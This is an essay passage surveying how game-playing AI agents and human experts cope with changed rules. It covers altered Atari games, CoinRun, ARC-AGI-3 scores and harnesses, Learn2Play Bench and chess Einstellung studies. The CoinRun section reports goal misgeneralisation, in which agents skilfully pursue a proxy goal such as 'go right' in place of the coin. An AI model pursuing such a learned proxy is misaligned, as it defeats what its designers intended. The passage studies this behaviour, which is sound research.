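The volunteers practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Each person saw only one game. The team excluded people who had stopped playing or had technical problems, so the analysis covers 128 of the 160 people who finished, or eight or nine per game. The paper gives the number of participants as 134 in one place and 128 elsewhere.

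The volunteers all played the variation last, and none replayed the original for comparison, so some of their improvement may come from practice. They could also learn during their 15 minutes with the new version, which the agents could not do, and they knew that the study was about changes to games. In nine of the 15 games, the confidence intervals for the volunteers' two scores overlap. In Pong, one of those nine, their change from −15 to −12 is a 55% improvement by the formula, but they were still losing badly.

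The human results are therefore better evidence that people's scores did not collapse than that they improved. Their worst loss was about 37%, on Ms. Pac-Man, where PPO lost 98%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the volunteers were tired, or that they had learned a safe route that the new maze no longer contained. If they had learned such a route, they had also overfitted to the maze, though far less than the agents. One of the deep agents, M-DQN, still scored 1,412 on the new maze, about twice the volunteers' average.

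The volunteers were also beginners, with little specialised skill to lose. The team excluded professional players because someone who is good at every video game would do well on the variation without transferring anything from the original. That is reasonable, but it means the study compares highly trained agents with people who had played for half an hour.

Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the first, rebuilt at least 45 Atari games in modern code for *JAXtari* and tested PPO on a wider set of changes to 15 of them. PPO again scored lower after most of the changes, including simplifications. But the team warns that some changes are not meaningful tests of generalisation because they alter the objective or the best strategy. Removing the monkeys from Kangaroo is a borderline case. The game becomes easier for people, who can guess that a mother should reach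 her child. An agent with no knowledge beyond its rewards has no reason to guess this, and the change also removes the source of points it had learned to use.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If an agent receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, changes of colour should hardly affect it. Blüml and colleagues found this broadly true of several such agents, but most of them still performed much worse when the gameplay changed. The most robust kind, SCoBots, chooses its moves with a decision tree, and its performance fell by less than 30% on nine of the 15 games.

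Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the problem to the coordinates. These agents usually receive positions measured from a corner of the screen. A reward five pixels to the player's right then produces a different input at every point on the screen, and the agent has to learn the same response again for each one. The team instead measured positions from an anchor object, usually the player's own character. If the whole scene shifts by c, the relative position of object i stays the same:

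(pᵢ + c) − (p_anchor + c) = pᵢ − p_anchor

Switching from ordinary to relative coordinates greatly reduced the drop in score on HackAtari variations. An agent based on a transformer network lost 30% of its score with ordinary coordinates and 4% with relative coordinates. For an agent based on a simpler network, the loss fell from 62% to 7%.

However, a plain PPO agent that saw only pixels also lost 7% in this test, which is hard to reconcile with its collapses in the 2025 study. The two studies used different sets of games and variations, and the newer agents had trained for a fifth as long. The average also leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so it could exclude a few total failures. The same agent lost 88% when the team shifted the whole image slightly.

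The gain from relative coordinates also depends on which object the designers choose as the anchor. In a simple game of tag, the transformer agent made 22.4 catches per episode when positions were measured from the player, but only 1.4 when they were measured from a fixed landmark. The designers had to know which object mattered, so part of the agent's robustness came from them.

### Strong Pong agents with weak world models

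Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next in the game from past screens and actions. The agent then practises inside the model as well as in the real game. A strong agent of this type might have an accurate model of the game, which could help it work out the consequences of a change to the game.

In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this expectation on five agents. They froze each agent's world model at the end of training and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, using the agent's own learning method. Then they tested the new policy in real Pong.

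| Agent | Original policy | Policy trained inside the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the five agents had close to a perfect score in Pong, but new policies that learned only from these agents' models lost badly. The fifth agent, DreamerV3, was already losing. When the team let an outside policy play inside the models, the ball sometimes vanished or changed direction for no reason. The new policies also did worse than the originals in at least 22 of 26 Atari games for each of the four agents that the team had the resources to test.

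Lu and colleagues suggest that the model only has to be accurate in situations close to the agent's current play, since new data from the real game keeps correcting it. They tested this by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. Two agents clearly got worse and one got slightly worse, but the other two did not, so their suggestion is at best part of the explanation. They also trained each agent only once.

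This experiment shows that an agent can win nearly every point in Pong without containing a model of the game good enough to learn Pong from, so a high score alone does not establish that an agent understands the game. The experiment does not show how these agents would handle a new version of Pong, because it did not change the rules.

### AlphaZero and altered chess

Chess allows cleaner changes than Atari because one can alter a single rule and leave the board and pieces alone. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, did this nine times for *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020). The variants include chess without castling, chess in which stalemate wins, and "torpedo" chess, in which pawns can advance two squares from anywhere.

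Small changes like these can change how a position should be judged. If stalemate counts as a win, some drawn endgames become wins. If pawns can move only one square at a time, a knight can safely go to a square where a two-square pawn advance would normally attack it. A network trained only on ordinary chess would misjudge both positions.

AlphaZero did not face this problem, because the team trained a new network from scratch for every variant, for a million steps each. The new networks made good use of the altered rules, playing the newly legal moves in a large share of their games and valuing the pieces differently from one variant to the next. At one minute per move, White scored 54.0% in torpedo chess, compared with 50.8% in ordinary chess.

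These results further support AlphaZero's method, but they are not evidence that a trained agent can adapt to a new rule. The strength of the new networks is also uncertain, because the variants had no established players to compare them with. The team assumed that the networks were about equally strong and relied partly on Kramnik's assessment of their play.

Human grandmasters already knew ordinary chess when they played a no-castling tournament in Chennai in January 2020, and 89% of the games had a winner. But because all the players were new to the variant, the results don't show how much of their usual strength they kept. To compare a trained network with them, one would have to make an ordinary chess network play the same variant without retraining it.

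### Unfamiliar partners

In cooperative games, a new partner can be as disruptive as a new rule. Self-play has some theoretical support in two-player zero-sum games partly because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable there, so two agents that have learned different equilibria can still safely play each other. This is not guaranteed in cooperative games. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right both work well when everyone follows the same convention, but drivers who follow different ones on the same road can collide.

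Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. During self-play, copies of an agent can develop a private code, in which a hint about red cards might come to mean "discard your oldest card". In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) paired agents from separate runs of the same training method. Each agent scored almost perfectly with its own copies, but the mixed pairs scored very badly. The team then shuffled labels such as the colours during training, so that no code could depend on them. This helped the agents cooperate with one another and with people.

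Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* reports that self-play agents worked well with copies of themselves but much less well with people. Agents that had trained with an imitation of human play did better. Strouse and colleagues (2021) later got good results without any human data by training an agent with many different partners, including half-trained ones that played badly (*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*).

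OpenAI Five, by contrast, worked with human teammates in Dota without special preparation, possibly because Dota players can do much without a shared code, whereas Hanabi players depend almost entirely on hints. Poor cooperation with strangers is therefore a serious risk of self-play, but how serious depends on how much the game rewards private conventions.

### CoinRun and the wrong goal

In most of the Atari failures, the agent stopped playing competently. An agent can also keep its skill but use it to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

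Their main example is CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the team moved it to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it usually ran past the coin to the end. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the team couldn't tell from the training score which one the agent had learned.

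The score after the change can wrongly suggest partial success. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59.13% of the time, but a program that just moved and jumped to the right at random collected it 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in the way. The agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the problem. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They trained another agent in mazes where keys were scarce, rewarding it for opening chests with them. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

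The goals agents acquire this way are surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes and then offered them 276 pairs of objects. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object was enough to predict which one an agent would choose more often. Many of the agents had trained on one goal and then another, and they often still preferred features of the first goal after the second stage.

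It is hard to guess which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent with the yellow gem followed colour. They predicted much of the behaviour with a simple model of how preferences develop in training, but only in small mazes with a known list of shapes and colours.

### Broader training

Broader training, the most obvious remedy for these failures, often works. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in it.

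The training variety has to include the feature that later changes, as the coverage argument would suggest. The agent trained on 100,000 levels had seen a huge range of obstacles, but the coin had never moved. The amount of variety needed also differs between tasks. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

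Rare exceptions may have little effect on training because they barely change the average score. If the coin is out of place in one level in 10,000 and is worth 10 points, an agent that always misses it there loses only 0.001 points per level on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on the levels with the highest regret, which is the gap between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. Such training keeps returning to levels with moved coins until the agent collects them. The paper proves that an agent close to the best average score can still fail on rare levels like these, but one whose highest regret is close to the minimum possible cannot. In experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, but they did not always find the policy that the theory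 describes.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced the Procgen benchmark, which tests breadth on a larger scale. A program generates new levels for each of its 16 games, including CoinRun, with different layouts, appearances and starting positions. In the standard test, an agent trains on 200 easy or 500 hard levels and then plays levels from the full range. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that strong methods such as PPO did significantly worse on the new levels in all 16 games. These levels follow the same rules as the training levels, so the test is milder than most of those in HackAtari.

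DeepMind built XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates the landscape, objects and goal of each game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents that trained on hundreds of thousands of these games. Without further training, they could make progress on nearly all of the new generated games in the test, and on some hand-designed ones such as hide and seek. They often did this by trying things until something worked, which is more robust than following a fixed routine. But each agent received a description of its goal, so it did not have to discover the goal itself.

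The successor, AdA, had to discover more about each task, because the rules for what happens when objects touch were hidden. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) gave it several attempts at each task. AdA's parameters were frozen during the test, but it used a memory of its earlier attempts to improve. On a set of hand-designed tasks, it adapted about as quickly as human players. An agent with frozen parameters can therefore avoid repeating its mistakes if its training rewarded learning within an episode.

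AdA is the strongest evidence that broad training can produce adaptable game agents. KataGo also trained on many rule sets, but its network received the rules as input and never had to work them out. But all of AdA's tasks used the same simulated world, body and controls, and it could not have played Pong or Go. Outside researchers have since built XLand-MiniGrid, a fast two-dimensional environment similar to XLand, which makes this kind of training possible without DeepMind's resources. A wider test needs a system that can at least attempt almost any game, as general-purpose language models can.

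## General-purpose models on games whose rules are not stated

A large language model can attempt a game it wasn't built for because it receives the screen as text and replies with the name of an action. It doesn't need the special encoding of board and moves that AlphaZero needed for each game, so researchers can give it an unfamiliar game and withhold the rules. Unlike the agents in the altered Atari games, a system that has never played a game has no trained skill to lose, so its score depends on how quickly it works out what its actions do and what counts as winning. DeepMind's AdA also had to discover hidden rules, but it had trained on a huge number of games from the same generator.

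### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes 135 small puzzle games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn, they press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

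Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what the goal is. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to format its reply. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and anything that works like an existing video game. A player should need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, which random play sometimes solves, and later levels combine several rules.

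The foundation paid more than 450 members of the public to test candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. Its description of the benchmark as 100% solvable by humans therefore means only that some people can finish each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 145 of 342 plays (42%) across the 25 public games ended with every level complete. All 10 players finished the easiest game, and 2 of 14 finished the hardest.

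### The efficiency score

ARC-AGI-3 rewards players for using few actions. If a system completes a level in *a* actions, its score for that level is

(h / a)²

where *h* is the human baseline, the number of actions taken by the median player among those who completed the level. Time spent thinking doesn't count. In the examples from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, people need 10 actions. A system that also takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and no level can earn more than 115%.

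Later levels count for more, because the weight of each level is its number. Suppose a system completes the first four levels of a five-level game. It matches the human baseline on the first three and takes twice as many actions on the fourth. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 46.7%

Even with perfect efficiency on those four levels, it could score at most 10/15, or 66.7%. The final score is the average over all games.

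The baseline excludes everyone who failed to complete a level, so a score of 100% is well above what an average tester achieves. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model failed to complete levels. The foundation stops a model at five times the baseline number of actions on a level, and a model that finished every level just inside that limit would score only 4%.

### From 0.5% to 7.8%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the held-out games, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. Since any completed level earns at least 4%, Opus 4.6 completed at most about an eighth of the levels, weighted so that later levels count for more.

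Later models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Replays of their games showed three common failures. The models identified what an action did in one place but didn't turn this into a general rule. They mistook the game for one from their training. And they sometimes completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next.

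In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on a test of small puzzles. By then it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI was puzzled that the same model scored so low, and looked into how the test worked.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies two problems with the official harness, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act. One was that the harness discarded the private reasoning GPT-5.6 Sol does before each reply. After every action, the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and guesses behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn.

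The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 screens. One level of a public game takes about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of such a level before reaching the end.

OpenAI ran the test again with two settings from its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning for later turns, and compaction summarises an overlong record instead of deleting part of it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

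OpenAI also estimated from the official recordings that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The model had solved an open problem in mathematics, but even with its memory restored, it scored lower on these games than the average tester.

Besides preserving memory, some harnesses let the model write the game's rules as a program and correct it as play continues, as Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) note in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* The model can then run the program to see what a move would do before using an action on it. If the real screen differs from the prediction, one of the rules must be wrong. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a related harness, in which the agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games to search its history and plan its moves. Strands Agents, which made the harness, reported that score itself.

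### GPT-6 Astra and the December results

ARC Prize now reports scores under two conditions. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing memory, which for OpenAI are preserved reasoning and compaction.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on held-out games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. It used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. The 62.7% is harder to interpret because a system could get roughly that score either by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline or by matching the baseline on five-eighths of the games and failing completely on the rest.

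OpenAI's models have a setting for how much they reason before replying. With the Standard harness, Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run also cost less, about $26,000 instead of $48,000, because Astra needed fewer actions. With the adapter, every score from medium effort up was between 98.4% and 99.9%. Long reasoning seems to matter most when the model has to reconstruct its understanding every turn.

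ARC Prize also observed that Astra described a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state. This may help explain Astra's much better result on the Standard harness, because a short list of correct rules can remain in a model's notes after the reasoning that produced it is gone.

ARC Prize released its annual results on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, at 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* confirms the adapter scores for Astra and Argon. It also lists 97.72% for Fable 5.2, presumably with the adapter, since that is far above its Standard score.

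| Model | Date (2026) | Games | Standard or earlier official harness | With the developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Held-out | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Held-out | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Held-out | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October–December | Held-out | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November–December | Held-out | 81.2% | 97.7% |
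| GPT-6.2 Astra | November–December | Held-out | 70.3% | 100% |

Many other models of late 2026 still do badly on these games. ARC Prize lists scores of 2.82% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.55% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. The same models scored 61.3% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles in which the player infers a rule from a few worked examples. Claims about what AI can do on unfamiliar games should therefore name the model.

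ARC Prize also runs a competition for systems built specially for the benchmark. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. A year earlier, a team from the same company won the preview competition with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. These systems are more like KataGo than GPT-6, because their developers knew what kind of game to expect.

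### Whether the model or the software earned the score

One possible explanation for the gap is that the low scores understated the models' ability. OpenAI argues that a benchmark always tests a model together with its settings, and that the official settings were unlike those its customers use. The human testers also remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not do.

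The other interpretation is that the high scores owe much to the surrounding software. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. When OpenAI published its July result, ARC Prize replied that it used one setup for every company to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

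ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games. With one harness, from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Its builders had apparently found strategies that suited some games and not others, so the improvement reflects their skill more than the model's.

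The Provider Adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games, so the model still has to discover every rule and goal. The adapter keeps the model's earlier reasoning and summarises it when the record grows too long. Astra scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, which shows that memory helped more than longer thought on each move, but it helped only because the model had learned something worth keeping.

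GPT-5.6 Sol's results support this. The same two features raised its score to only 38.3%, even on easier games. With the Standard harness, the score on held-out games rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, so most of the improvement between the two models does not depend on the adapter. Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared 7.8% with 99.9%, which mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of better memory.

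The first reading therefore seems closer to the truth for general memory features, and the second for harnesses tuned to a benchmark. The adapter score is more relevant to someone deciding whether to use one of these systems, provided the product they use has the same features. The Standard score measures how well a model manages when it can rely only on its own notes.

### Public and held-out games

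Anyone can play the 25 public games, and developers can study them before testing a system. ARC Prize holds out the other 110. It uses 55 of these to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of a leak because the games are sent to the companies' servers. It guards the remaining 55 more tightly and uses them for the competition. The held-out games are harder and deliberately share few mechanics with the public ones.

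Scores on the public games are weak evidence of how a system would handle a new game. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying recorded human moves. The program is a lookup table and would be useless on any other game.

Holding games out is only a partial solution, because a developer can still train a model on many similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. During a test of Gemini 3, the model named the right colour for each number in a grid in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither colours nor the benchmark's name. The foundation concludes that Gemini's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

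Nobody has shown that GPT-6 trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation cannot see the training data of closed models, and the public games had been available for months. If a model has practised on thousands of invented grid games with hidden rules, another such game is not far outside its training setting. The model would still have to work out the new game's rules, but its score would be weaker evidence of how it would handle other kinds of unfamiliar situations, as was true of AdA's success in XLand.

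### Learn2Play Bench

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system does on its first attempt at a game. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests how much systems improve over repeated attempts. It introduces 20 text games whose hidden rules are new or run against common sense. In one, the player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch, and working hard doesn't help. Players know the goal and the available actions, which makes the task easier in one respect than ARC-AGI-3. Each agent played most games five times and the hardest five games ten times. Its parameters stayed fixed, so it could improve only by using its record of earlier rounds.

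For comparison, between 21 and 30 college students played each game. The table shows a player's best round and typical round in each game, averaged over all games. OpenCode is an open-source harness, Claude Code is Anthropic's, and Codex is OpenAI's.

| Player | Best round | Average round |
|---|---|---|
| Best student on each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Best five students on each game | 75.1 | 47.1 |
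| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 |

In their best rounds, the best students scored higher than any agent. This comparison favours people because it sets the best of more than 20 students on each game against an agent's average over three trials. In an average round, the strongest agents did better than even these selected students. The harness also mattered here. Moving from OpenCode to Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in its best rounds by 17 points.

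People and agents also improved in different ways. In the games that stayed the same from round to round, Li and colleagues measured how similar a player's actions were in consecutive rounds, which averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a round that went worse than the one before, people set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The agents tended to find a strategy that worked fairly well and then repeat it. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one Claude Opus 5 agent failed several times, concluded that more valuable gems were impossible, and kept making the ones it knew.

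The size of this difference is uncertain because the human figures come from the three students with the highest peaks on each game, who will tend to have more record-breaking rounds. The agent figures also combine strong models with weak ones. Repetition can also be an advantage. Agents beat the best students at games that required long sequences of correct steps or exact calculation, and in one of these games some students stopped running tests in later rounds.

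A system that keeps its experience as a summary can also lose the evidence it needs. In the gem game, one method rewrote the agent's instructions after each round. When a combination failed, the method added a rule against many others the agent had never tried, including one that would have worked. With the model Kimi K3, keeping the full record of earlier rounds beat all five alternatives that Li and colleagues tried in the same setup. With Claude Opus 5, two of the methods that processed the record reached higher peaks, so the best way to store experience seems to depend on the model.

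Some agents learned a rule but could not use it well. In a game about a haunted inn, Claude Opus 5 correctly stated which guests could not stay in which rooms, then gave rooms to the early guests without thinking ahead and had no safe room left for a later one. It planned better in the next round.

In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout changed between rounds while the rule stayed the same. Li and colleagues compared how fast agents improved with and without these changes. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 4.90 points per round without the changes and 2.23 with them. Claude Opus 5 gained 4.10 and 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max gained slightly more with the changes. Weaker agents sometimes chose the third item on a menu, for example, because it had worked before, even though the menu had changed. This is the same kind of shortcut as watching the opponent's paddle in Pong, but the agents learned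 it during a few rounds of play instead of during training.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 76.2 on Learn2Play Bench. Neither the scales nor the harnesses are comparable, but the games also reward different things. A level of ARC-AGI-3 ends as soon as the player reaches the goal, so the player has no reason to look for a second solution. In Learn2Play Bench, a player who settles for a strategy that partly works gives up points in every later round.

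### How many times a system must see a rule

Onoda and colleagues asked how many examples a system needs before it can predict what a new game will do. They call each rule a mechanic (for example, a tile rotates whatever lands on it) and each time the rule occurs an exposure. They identified 69 mechanics in 20 of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A system has learned a mechanic once it correctly predicts at least 80% of the affected cells on one exposure and on every later one. Counting only the affected cells matters because copying the previous screen gets 98.8% of all cells right.

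Their system, WARC, is a network with 35 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. It first trained on recordings of people playing other ARC-AGI-3 games. During a new game, it predicted each screen before seeing it, then adjusted its parameters. WARC learned half of the 69 mechanics within about 80 exposures and 81% by the end of the recordings. When the researchers froze its parameters, it learned only 10. Without the earlier training on other games, it learned about half.

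The model generalised beyond its examples. After a single move upwards in one game, it correctly predicted the first move to the left. But it also overgeneralised. Once it had learned how an object moved, it predicted that the object would pass through the first wall in its way, a mistake the frozen version made less often.

Eighty exposures is probably far more than a person needs. People can finish some levels in 50 actions or fewer, so they must be able to act on a rule after seeing it a few times. However, acting on a rule is not the same as predicting its effect cell by cell, and Onoda and colleagues did not test people or language models in this way.

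They also used WARC to guide a simple program that explores a game by choosing actions with unfamiliar results. This raised the program's efficiency score on the public games from 0.15% to 0.46%, and it scored 0.20% on hidden ones. The researchers then replaced WARC with a perfect predictor of the next screen. The score rose only to 1.39%, and the program never completed a level in five of the 25 games. It still chose actions only because they led to new screens, and it had no method for inferring the goal.

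## Human experts when familiar conditions change

The volunteers who played the altered Atari games were beginners. Psychologists have also tested experts, such as chess masters, bridge players and tax practitioners. Many of them lost part of their advantage when something familiar changed, and in one study the experts did worse than students.

### Recall of chess positions

In an experiment that William Chase and Herbert Simon published in 1973, chess players looked at a position from the middle of a game for five seconds, then tried to rebuild it from memory. Experts did far better than beginners, but most of their advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov, 2020) cites this as evidence that expertise is brittle, meaning it can fail badly after a seemingly minor change.

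The usual explanation is that experts store patterns. A strong player has seen certain small groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, many times and can remember each group as a single unit, or chunk. Suppose a person can hold five things in mind after a brief look. A beginner who remembers single pieces recalls five, while a master whose chunks contain four pieces each recalls 20. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites Chase and Simon's estimate that masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to acquire.

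A random board contains few of these patterns, so a master has to remember it almost piece by piece, as a beginner does. But Fernand Gobet and Simon found in 1996 that strong players remember slightly more of a random position than weak ones, and a later meta-analysis found the same. Stored patterns can explain this too, because some pieces will form a familiar group by chance, and a player who knows more groups will recognise more of them.

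Chess players also seem to remember the exact squares the pieces stand on. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) point out in *Inflexibility of Experts* that recall gets worse when experimenters shift part of a position across the board or show its mirror image. A mirror image changes the squares but preserves how the pieces attack and defend one another. The Atari agents that measured positions from a corner of the screen had a similar weakness.

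These experiments tested memory, and a master who can't recall a random position might still find a better move in it than a beginner would. But memory also matters for play. Kilov describes a 1991 study by Pertti Saariluoma in which experts at blindfold chess could not keep track of the pieces when the moves were random, and a player who doesn't know where the pieces are can't calculate what will happen next.

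### Familiar solutions that hide better ones

Experience can also hurt performance when the rules and materials stay the same. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water using jugs of known sizes. The first five problems could all be solved by the same long method. For example, with jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, one can get 100 units by filling the largest jug, then pouring off 21 units once and 3 units twice.

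In the next two problems the long method still worked, but so did a shorter one. To get 20 from jugs of 23, 49 and 3, a person can calculate 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 or 23 − 3. Over 80% of participants kept using the long method. Luchins then set a problem that only the short method could solve, such as getting 25 from jugs of 28, 76 and 3. Of the people who had practised the long method, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a control group that had skipped the five practice problems.

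Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. It doesn't require years of training, since Luchins's participants showed it after solving just five problems. It can also be mild. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, gave 60 students anagrams in which three of the letters either spelled a familiar word or did not. The students took 15.3 seconds on average when the letters spelled a word and 13.4 seconds when they didn't, but the number they solved did not differ significantly.

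In 1990, Saariluoma tested for the effect in chess by giving six players problems that had both a familiar solution and a better one. Only 11% of their answers were the best solution. For a second group of similar strength, Saariluoma moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69% found the best one. Players of this level could therefore find the better solution, and the first group missed it because the familiar one was there.

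### How much chess masters lose

Bilalić and colleagues measured this loss by showing 34 strong players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways. One was the smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence in which White sacrifices the queen to make Black block its own king's escape square. The other took only three moves but was less familiar. The players had unlimited time and knew they were looking for the shortest win.

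Anyone who missed the shorter mate then saw an almost identical position, in which one black bishop had moved and the smothered mate no longer worked. A separate group of 24 weaker players saw only this second position.

| Players | Average rating | Found the short mate with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 2,554 | 100% | – |
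| International masters | 2,443 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 2,305 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 2,129 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1,895 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1,677 | – | 13% |
| Class C (average players) | 1,506 | – | 0% |

When the smothered mate was available, international masters did about as well as Class A players did without it. Likewise, masters did about as well as Class B players, and candidate masters about as well as Class C players. In each case, the familiar solution lowered the stronger players' performance by about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points above an opponent should score about 97% of the points.

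This comparison is between experts who faced the distraction and weaker players who did not. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the original position to some players below candidate master, and all of them missed the shorter mate. So the experts' extra knowledge stopped helping them, but it didn't make them worse than weaker players at the same problem.

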